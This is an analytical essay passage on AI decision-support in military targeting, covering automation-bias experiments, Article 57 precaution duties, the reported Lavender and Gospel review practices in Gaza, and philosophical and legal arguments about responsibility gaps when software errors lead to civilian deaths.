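Foster adds a consideration missing from all these rankings, which is how the options came to be limited. Jill, a new graduate, chooses to become a teacher after her society has closed civil engineering, the career she wanted, to women. Foster thinks this history should affect how we judge her choice, and that it might do so even if she would have chosen teaching anyway. In that case, the restriction would make no difference by Frankfurt's test. But Frankfurt was asking whether to hold the chooser responsible, and Foster is partly concerned with how other people treated her. The same concern applies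 to a commander whose superiors told the software to leave out every plan that puts their own troops at risk. She may have wanted the air strike all along, but her superiors still decided something she was supposed to weigh.

### Experts who consider one plan

All this assumes that people choose by comparing options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army Research Institute, examined people who mostly do not. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult or unusual incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and used it to ask what the officer had noticed, what else he could have done and why he had acted as he did.

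The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. These points were hard to find because the officers rarely felt they had been choosing. When an officer couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish beginner might have done, or suggested one themselves.

At 127 of the 156 points (81 per cent), the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. Officers compared two or more options at 18 points at most (under 12 per cent). Eight of those came from an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week, where the commanders conferred in groups. At the remaining 11 points, officers faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. About 85 per cent of all decisions took less than a minute.

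When the officers had doubts about a plan, they often tested it by imagining how it would go. One had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the metal supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to attach it, and realized this would endanger everyone. He rejected a second piece of equipment for the same reason, and then a different way of using it. His fourth idea was a belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which the crew could fasten from behind. He had considered four options in under a minute without comparing any two of them.

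The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, another crew on a ladder below caught her. A rope around her wrists would have been better, but the officer did not think of it until later, because ropes were no longer commonly used for rescues. His experience had also limited him to a short list of options that left out the best one.

Klein and colleagues guarded against one bias by asking about comparisons first and looking for other explanations only when the officers described none. But the officers were speaking from memory and may have forgotten alternatives they thought of only briefly. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. They also did not assess whether the decisions were correct, so the study shows how experienced officers decide but not that this is the best way.

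It seems sensible to conclude from these officers that people can decide without comparing options. If deciding required comparison, as many textbooks assume, the officers would have made few decisions. But they did have alternatives, and used them when the first idea failed. The man on the overpass would have been in serious trouble if he had been offered only the harness and could only approve it.

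The study has no direct evidence on whether it matters that he thought of the harness himself, because at none of the 156 decision points did an officer pick from options that someone else had supplied. Thinking of an option oneself probably matters mainly because of the knowledge that comes with it. In another case, an officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had too little effect, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the fire was not behaving as he expected.

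The fire officer used the same understanding to form his plan and to predict what should happen if it was right. An officer who gets a plan from software starts without those expectations. She could form them by asking what she would see in the yard if the trucks carried rockets, and what she would see if they carried grain. If she has the experience and time to do that, the plan can become as much her own as one she devised herself. Commanders routinely do this with their staffs' proposals. If she checks only whether the plan looks reasonable, she is relying on a single option, as the fire officer did, but without the knowledge that made it safe for him to do so.

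Fire officers also learn quickly whether they were right. One knew that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of water reaching the source of a fire. A targeting officer may see within minutes that a strike destroyed a building, but might not learn for months, if ever, whether there were rockets inside. Years of approving strikes could therefore make her more confident without making her better at recognising a bad one.

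In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach US Army officers, worry about where future experts will come from. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and deliberate well about it, which people acquire only through practice. Officers who regularly accept a system's recommendations get less of that practice, even if the recommendations are good. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it fits what Klein and colleagues found. The officers they studied needed to consider only one plan because they had spent decades making choices for themselves.

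### What Article 57 asks of someone shown one target

The law is stricter about considering alternatives than the psychology might suggest. Under the rule of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims), attackers must look for the option that endangers civilians least when they choose the means and methods of attack. They must do the same when they choose a target, if a choice is possible between objectives that offer a similar military advantage.

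The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. The ICRC regards both duties as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The United States has taken the position that the duty to choose between objectives is not absolute and depends on the mission and on how much risk the attacker can accept.

Suppose Varga's screen shows the warehouse and one complete plan for bombing it. The first duty applies even though there is only one target, because the weapon, the hour and the direction of attack can still be changed. The software has filled in these details, but a safer plan may still be feasible. Varga has to find out whether a smaller bomb would be enough, or whether the strike can wait until the people nearby have left.

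The second duty depends on what it means for a choice to be "possible". Suppose the launchers for these rockets stand in an empty field ten kilometres away, and destroying them would be about as useful as destroying the rockets. The software ranks targets by how certain their locations are and shows only the warehouse, which it ranks first. It makes more sense to call a choice possible if the force could practicably have found the launchers than to say Varga had no choice because she knew only of the warehouse. If her knowledge settled the question, an armed force could free itself from the duty by building a screen that shows one target at a time. The broader reading also fits the rest of the article, which addresses the people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The planners include the staff who set what the software searches for and how much of it is displayed.

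Whether Varga herself breaks the law depends on what she could reasonably have known and done at the time, so she does not break it merely because a safer target exists somewhere. If she asks her staff what else would stop the rockets and they find nothing, she has probably done enough. If she could have had an answer in ten seconds and never asked, her position is much weaker. If the enemy will fire the rockets in two minutes, even asking may not be feasible.

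Software could help by showing the expected danger to civilians beside each target. *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024) argues that systems which go further, and claim to recommend whether an attack is proportionate, are unfit for the purpose because they produce their output in a fundamentally different way from legal reasoning. This objection has less force against software that only compares danger, because a system can estimate that one strike would kill more civilians than another without weighing lives against military advantage. But under Article 57, someone must first judge that the two targets offer a similar military advantage, and that person needs to know what the attack is for.

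Both duties require comparing plans, which the fire officers seldom did. An officer planning an attack can test a single plan for proportionality by asking whether the harm she expects is excessive. But to judge whether the plan keeps harm to a minimum, she has to compare it with the other feasible plans. If she stops at the first acceptable plan, she may satisfy the rule of proportionality and still fail to take the precautions the law requires. She has to look for a second plan if she has until tomorrow, though the first acceptable one may be all that is feasible when rockets are about to launch.

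## Whether people can and do reject what a system recommends

An officer who finds a better plan than the one a system recommends may still not reject the recommendation. She may be unwilling to because she trusts the software more than her own reading of the evidence. Or she may be unable to because another target is due in a minute or her superiors have told her to treat the system's list of targets as an order. Researchers can test willingness using volunteers and pictures of aircraft, but ability depends on the staffing, orders and deadlines of a particular war, so most of the evidence about it comes from journalists' sources and the armed forces.

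### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, which they call an error of omission. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a grain store because the software labeled it a rocket depot, or fail to notice that families have moved in next door because no alert prompted her to look.

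Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Their cases cover Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defences.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a system's output when they should have followed it, so a high rate of rejection does not prove good judgement. This fault can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of a US warship overrode a correct identification by their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

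### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the baseline study for military tasks, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, such as the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds.

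In each test round, the participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right. They described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in training. In some rounds, the participant received no advice and the first answer was final.

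People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know.

These percentages measure how readily participants deferred, and some were right to change their answers, since the advice was correct about half the time. Participants deferred slightly more in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could not see one of the aircraft's features. That may be sensible, because someone who can't see the tail has little reason to insist on a first guess. But it also means that participants relied more on the adviser when they were less able to check the advice.

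### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were also 25 or under and had attended university.

The main comparison covered only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. These were the results when the adviser was an AI.

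| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, on either pair of figures (3.9 against 8.3 per cent, or 9.0 against 18.2). The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, but those differences explain little of the gap in either pair.

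Most of the difference between the raw percentages and the model's figures comes from the denominator. The raw percentages divide by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not have led anyone into an error. The model uses only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Since the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have contained wrong advice. The cadets followed the AI into an error in 20 rounds, which is 7.8 per cent of 258. For the public, the equivalent figure is 143 out of 796, or 18.0 per cent. The larger figures are the better guide to what happens when a system makes a mistake, but they are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the cadets of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

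The figures of about 45 per cent are harder to interpret, because they very likely include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues describe them as rejections of correct advice, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But if the AI was right in about half the rounds, 229 unchanged answers out of roughly 258 would mean that the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, about 200 of those 229 answers were correct from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

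The cadets showed good judgment in one respect, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The description of the adviser's training made almost no difference to the public. The cadets also worried more than the public about the dangers of AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

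Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public got 52 per cent of their practice rounds right, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little to lose by taking advice. The gap between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

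### From aircraft pictures to targets

The cadets were student volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They did the task in 2025, while the public did it in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar. Three years of using chatbots could have changed how readily people take advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising a wing requires no knowledge of technology, but this is true only of the identification itself.

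The cadets also gave their own answers before they saw any advice. An officer at a targeting screen usually sees the recommendation first, so she has less of her own judgment to check it against. The experiment could therefore understate how often officers would follow a mistaken recommendation.

The cadets also had no chance to get used to a good system, because the advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system get 200 targets right in a row has more reason to trust it than the cadets had, and may pay less attention to the next target.

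The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. Some staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike, when they counted on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Participants also received one recommendation at a time and chose between two answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice that a list lacks a safer plan.

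Research on serving officers has so far dealt mainly with their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which some military participants trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how to use and oversee it. In 2025 Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which members of the US military judged imaginary systems whose features varied at random. This method can show which features make officers trust a system, but not whether the same officers would catch a wrong recommendation late in a long shift.

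At most, one can conclude that future officers with some training often reject bad advice when they can see the evidence, have a few seconds to look at it, and are not told to hurry.

### Approving an attack and vetoing one

An officer "in the loop" has to approve each attack, while an officer "on the loop" can only veto it. The difference matters most when the officer doesn't have time to check everything.

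Suppose software proposes 30 strikes an hour, one in ten is a mistake, and a reviewer needs four minutes to check each proposal. She can check 15 an hour, and she is equally careful whether she has to approve strikes or can only veto them. If strikes need her approval, the other 15 don't happen, and the force loses some good opportunities. If she has only a veto, the other 15 go ahead, and about three unexamined mistakes get through every two hours.

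A veto may also be harder to use for psychological reasons. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If officers feel the same way, they will find it easier to let a doubtful strike go ahead than to approve one.

An armed force can turn a requirement for human approval into something close to a veto without changing the written rule. If superiors expect officers to approve everything on a list and to justify each refusal, only refusing takes time and evidence. Equipment settings can have a similar effect. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the Patriot missile system's automated settings before the two Patriot accidents of 2003, which killed three people. With those settings, crews had to intervene quickly to prevent an engagement.

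### What the pace of strikes can show

Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", partly because it lets forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

In the US campaign against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken, according to Kahn and colleagues. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

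A pace of one target every 86.4 seconds could still leave time to deliberate if several teams worked in parallel. Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and a hundred teams would have had well over two hours. The pace is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone deliberated unless the number of teams is known.

Staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war, so even the number of teams wouldn't settle the matter. Israel's military had long kept such a "target bank", according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. An air force can spend years preparing such targets and then attack hundreds of them in a day.

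Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets came from a bank like this, and each needs a five-minute check that nothing has changed. Ten teams have a total of 14,400 minutes in a day. Checking the old targets takes 4,500 minutes, which leaves 99 minutes for each of the 100 new ones. The average is about 14 minutes, although no target received 14 minutes. A different force could produce the same average by giving each old target 15 minutes and each new one nine.

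Earlier vetting can go out of date, as it did for the school in Minab, so a five-minute check is enough only if it would reveal a change since the vetting.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, examines how much time military lawyers had to review targets. Israel's air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign in Gaza in October 2023, or 36 an hour. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If they reviewed every target, each lawyer had less than 17 minutes per target, which Elliott thinks is too little for diligent review.

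A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments under the article that lawyers don't have to review every file, and that well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves and ask when they are unsure. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so it was hard to believe that so many targets were urgent enough to justify a shortened procedure.

The number of lawyers limits how many mistakes they can catch, though Cox is right that it doesn't limit how many lawful decisions a force can make. Cox reports that raising a legal concern several times prevented a strike that would have caused civilian casualties.

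### Lavender and Gospel

The most serious claims that people approved targets without real review concern two systems Israel used in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings that may have a military use, and Lavender compiles information about people.

Abraham's *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the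 raw intelligence or asking why it had selected someone. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

This check could catch very few mistakes. It might reveal that a woman was now using a militant's old phone. But the sources said that Lavender also sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name, and confirming that the person was a man would not expose those errors. If one in ten of the 37,000 was a mistake, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. The error rate may have varied, because staff lowered the score needed to make someone a target on days when they were short of targets. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

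The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* reports that another user did dozens of these reviews a day and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human". Some of Abraham's sources defended the arrangement. One senior officer trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought junior militants did not justify the hours a proper investigation would take.

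If these accounts are accurate, automation bias is only part of the explanation. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is that people over-rely on it. But Abraham's sources described superiors who had decided that checking was not worth the time, and who shouted at staff for more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame an organisation's leaders, rather than a bias in the person at the screen, when procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Even a West Point cadet who was good at spotting wrong answers would catch few errors under such orders, because nobody would look at the evidence that could reveal them.

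### Israel's denial and the later reporting

The Israeli military immediately rejected the account in April 2024, denying that it used any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Fortune (2024), which reported this reply, could not verify the unnamed officers' claims.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes its official procedure in a longer statement. An analyst identifies a target after independently examining the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The military last updated the statement on 19 October 2026 and still holds this position.

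Elliott thinks that both sides could be telling the truth, with the military describing how its staff are supposed to use the tools and the officers describing what happened under pressure. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. This explanation accounts for much of the dispute, but not all of it. The Post's sources said that Lavender used a percentage score to predict whether a person belonged to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it used any such system.

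The Post's investigation is the most useful later evidence, partly because it drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Post reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Citing this investigation, Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept.

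The Post's investigation supports them only in part. It also reported that the military at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male, as Abraham's sources had also claimed. The Post therefore gives good reason to doubt that reviews normally took 20 seconds, but it adds to the evidence that some reviews checked almost nothing.

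The reports may describe different moments, units or kinds of target. An analyst could have spent five hours on a building Gospel had recommended while an officer elsewhere spent 20 seconds on a suspected junior militant. Sophia Goodfriend's sources in *Kill Lists*, published in the London Review of Books, also confirm that the army used both systems widely, but this doesn't establish how long people spent on each target.

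The pace of the campaign doesn't show which account is right either. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite official figures of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the centre that produced targets. If all of them had spent eight hours a day only on vetting, they would have had more than five person-hours for every target attacked. They certainly had less, since some had other duties and many recommendations presumably never led to an attack. But the number of strikes alone didn't force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. If officers did decide that quickly, it was because of how the army divided its staff and what it told them to check.

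In *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze reasonably concludes from the reports that such systems are not inherently unlawful, but that the ways armed forces reportedly use them may leave people without the time and space to deliberate. But time alone is not enough. One source told +972 that staff went through Gospel's suggestions with a checklist. An officer could spend an hour on a checklist and still not learn who lives in a building if no item covers that.

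A record of what people rejected, and why, would be the best evidence of real review. Elliott cites Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, as saying that lawyers and commanders sometimes send proposed targets back, but gives no figures. When Israel tried out Gospel in 2021, its developers had plenty of examples of targets to train it on but none of potential targets that analysts had examined and rejected, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Those examples could have helped the system avoid repeating bad suggestions and shown outsiders how often analysts said no.

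### Who is in a position to refuse

Rank affects what people know about a recommendation and what they can do about it. According to the Post's investigation in the NZ Herald, an Israeli analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders had the authority to refuse a target, but the reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who distrusted algorithms therefore could not have known which findings to doubt. One former senior official was not sure that even the people who prepared the reports knew where the findings came from.

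Analysts have the opposite problem, because they can see the evidence but need a superior to listen. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had long allowed junior analysts to bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former military leaders told the Post that this culture weakened as the unit emphasized technology more. Before 7 October, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. She was trying to raise an alarm rather than overrule a machine, but an analyst who thinks a recommended target is a mistake needs the same access.

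The unit also cut the number of its Arabic specialists, although an internal audit had found that some of its software misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. An officer who doubts the software's interpretation of an intercepted call cannot replace it with her own if she knows no Arabic and has nobody to ask.

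## Responsibility when many people and a machine share a decision

An officer who knows no Arabic approves a strike because software has misinterpreted an intercepted call about watermelons as talk of bombs. She made the decision, and the dead men's families will want to know who made it and why. Acting with responsibility means being someone they can ask, giving one's reasons, and accepting the consequences if those reasons were bad. A person can decide without doing any of this, as when a contractor has the power to stop a strike but nobody records the contractor's name.

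Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armed forces owe it to their enemies, at a minimum, that someone can be responsible for the decision to kill them. If nobody can be, the force in his view treats them like vermin. He adds that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

### Causing, answering, deserving blame and being liable

Major Brandt approves a strike on a grain warehouse that the software has wrongly labelled a rocket depot. The bomb kills six labourers.

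Many people helped cause these deaths. The pilot dropped the bomb, an engineer trained the software, and a farmer sent his trucks out at night, which made the traffic look suspicious. The farmer did nothing wrong, so a person can help cause a death without being to blame for it.

Brandt is answerable for the strike because it makes sense to ask her why she approved it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gives this as one meaning of responsibility: a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs. In the other meaning, others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. Brandt might explain that she studied the images for an hour and that two independent informants had reported rockets. She would then have answered for the strike, and people might reasonably conclude that she does not deserve blame.

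Legal liability is also distinct from blame. A state may have to compensate the labourers' families even if nobody in its forces deserves blame, and an officer may deserve blame for carelessness that no criminal court can punish.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers have traditionally held that people can be blamed for an act only if they know what they are doing and have control over it. In Matthias's version, they must know the facts surrounding the act, decide freely, and be able to choose among suitable alternatives. Frankfurt's case of the hidden device suggests that they may not need the alternatives.

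Brandt did not know that the building held grain. Whether this excuses her depends on what she could reasonably have found out. If the file contained a photograph of the grain and she had an hour to look at it, she is to blame for not looking. If the mistake came from training data that neither she nor her staff could inspect, she has a good excuse for believing that the building held rockets.

She could still be at fault for acting on that belief, because officers can know roughly how often a system is wrong. At the error rate of one in ten reported for Lavender, an officer who approves 50 targets without examining them should expect about five mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. She doesn't know which targets are wrong, but she can't say she had no reason to expect a mistake. A superior who knew the same figure and told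 her not to check is more to blame, because he had more power to change the procedure.

Control also comes in degrees. Brandt had some control over whether the bomb fell, because she could press "reject". But she could not change that the recommendation reached her with 20 seconds to spare, or that her superiors reprimanded officers who refused. It is fair to ask her why she approved a strike she had no time to check, and to ask her superiors why she had to choose under those conditions.

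### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual that describes what they will do. If a machine behaves as described, the user is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn during use don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, learns which kinds are easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmers can reply that their algorithm was suitable and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars.

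The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules during use, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do.

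This is the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society will have to deal with it, because people will not give up the machines.

Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. An aircraft directed by advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It was not a malfunction, and a human who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

1. In a just war, someone must be able to bear responsibility fairly for the deaths, especially those of civilians.
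2. The programmers can't fairly bear it. They may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander can't fairly bear it if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence the choice without determining it.
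4. The machine can't bear it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine can't suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers. The children are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to be responsible themselves.

### Does the gap exist when a person approves the attack?

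Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem until the speed of combat pushed people out of the decision. But Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem remains even when people make the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that software has labelled friend or foe. Sparrow left open whether we can hold the pilot responsible for shooting if a label is wrong.

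Part of the argument does not apply to decision-support systems. In Sparrow's case, nobody decided to attack the surrendering soldiers, and the programmers and the commander lacked control. Brandt did decide to attack the warehouse, and the main problem was that Brandt and the pilot lacked knowledge. Whether anyone else deserves the blame depends on why the software was wrong.

If the army knew that the software confuses grain stores with rocket depots at harvest time, the people who kept using it during the harvest are to blame. If a week of testing would have revealed the fault, whoever skipped the tests is to blame. If no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed it, perhaps nobody is to blame and the deaths were an accident, as they might be if the enemy had fooled a reliable informant. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically*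 impossible to find anyone responsible.

The size of the gap in decision support therefore depends on how often the software makes mistakes nobody could have foreseen. Such mistakes should be more common with software that keeps learning during use than with a fixed model the army has tested on similar towns.

Matthias argued that having an expert verify every output is not a practical way to close the responsibility gap when the software is meant to make up for a shortage of experts. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, which nobody would need if there were enough experts to check it. Armed forces are in a similar position when they buy targeting software because they have too few analysts.

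It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible when several people each did something slightly wrong. Chateigner (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* that responsibility spreads across designers, operators and policymakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible.

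The strike on the school in Minab may be an example. According to the press accounts, an analyst recorded the changes in a tool that wasn't linked to the main database, several people reviewed the building without updating its entry, and some staff counted on Maven to flag old information. Each may have thought somebody else would catch the mistake. People could have prevented the error by ordinary means, such as making one named person answer for each entry, so this isn't the gap Matthias described.

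### Commanders answer for what they deploy

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap in responsibility results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices and is not inherent in the technology.

Filler models responsibility on that of a ship's captain. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Commanders who use targeting software have a similar duty. They may not use the software in a particular town if nobody can reliably understand how it will behave there, and if they use it anyway, they are responsible for that choice.

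This is a good reply to Sparrow's claim about commanders. A commander can be blamed for deciding to use the machine without controlling each choice it makes. It is also fair to remove a captain after a collision she never intended, since she accepted that risk with the post. But the reply doesn't justify imprisoning an officer for a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, which would be the injustice Sparrow warned about.

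The reply also assumes that the commander could have learned about the system's weaknesses and refused to use it. If the defence ministry bought the software, the contractor keeps the training data secret, and headquarters orders every brigade to use it, people above the brigade commander have to answer for deploying it. Filler warns that leaders may treat AI as a "moral car wash", putting so many layers of computation and confidence scores between themselves and the killing that it feels technically authorised and no longer their own act.

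### States answer for their forces

The international law of state responsibility treats what soldiers do in their official capacity as an act of their state. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The labourers' families would not have to identify who made the mistake or prove what that person was thinking. A state can therefore be liable even when no individual deserves blame, which closes much of the gap in liability.

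The idea that a state can be responsible in its own right also has a philosophical basis. *AI and the future of IR* distinguishes the moral agency of individuals from that of institutions and from the "synthetic" agency of machines.

In practice, the families have few ways to make a claim. They usually depend on their own government to bring a case, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They also need to show that the attack broke the law, and the attacking state may argue that it made a reasonable mistake and so broke no law. Even a state that pays may never find out who let the software run at harvest time, or may never tell the families.

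### What criminal law requires

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, prosecutors must prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, unless a rule provides otherwise. To be guilty of attacking civilians, an officer must have intentionally directed the attack at them. To be guilty of a disproportionate attack, she must have launched it knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means she lacked the required intent or knowledge. If Brandt honestly believed that she was attacking a rocket depot, she is not guilty of intentionally attacking civilians, even if she was careless.

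Some courts have required less. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not negligence, is enough to make an attack on civilians wilful. The officer who approves 50 targets without examining them, knowing that about five are probably wrong, would be at greater legal risk under this standard than Brandt.

Under the court's statute, a military commander can also be liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If Brandt made an honest mistake, she committed none, and neither did the software, because it can't form an intent. Her commander then isn't liable under this rule, however badly he ran the targeting cell.

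Even without AI, a strike can kill civilians and lead to no criminal charges. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the personnel involved did not know they were striking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, explaining that the term "war crime" typically applies only to intentional acts. National law can go further. US military law, for example, makes it an offence to neglect one's duties, even without intent to harm.

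### The moral crumple zone

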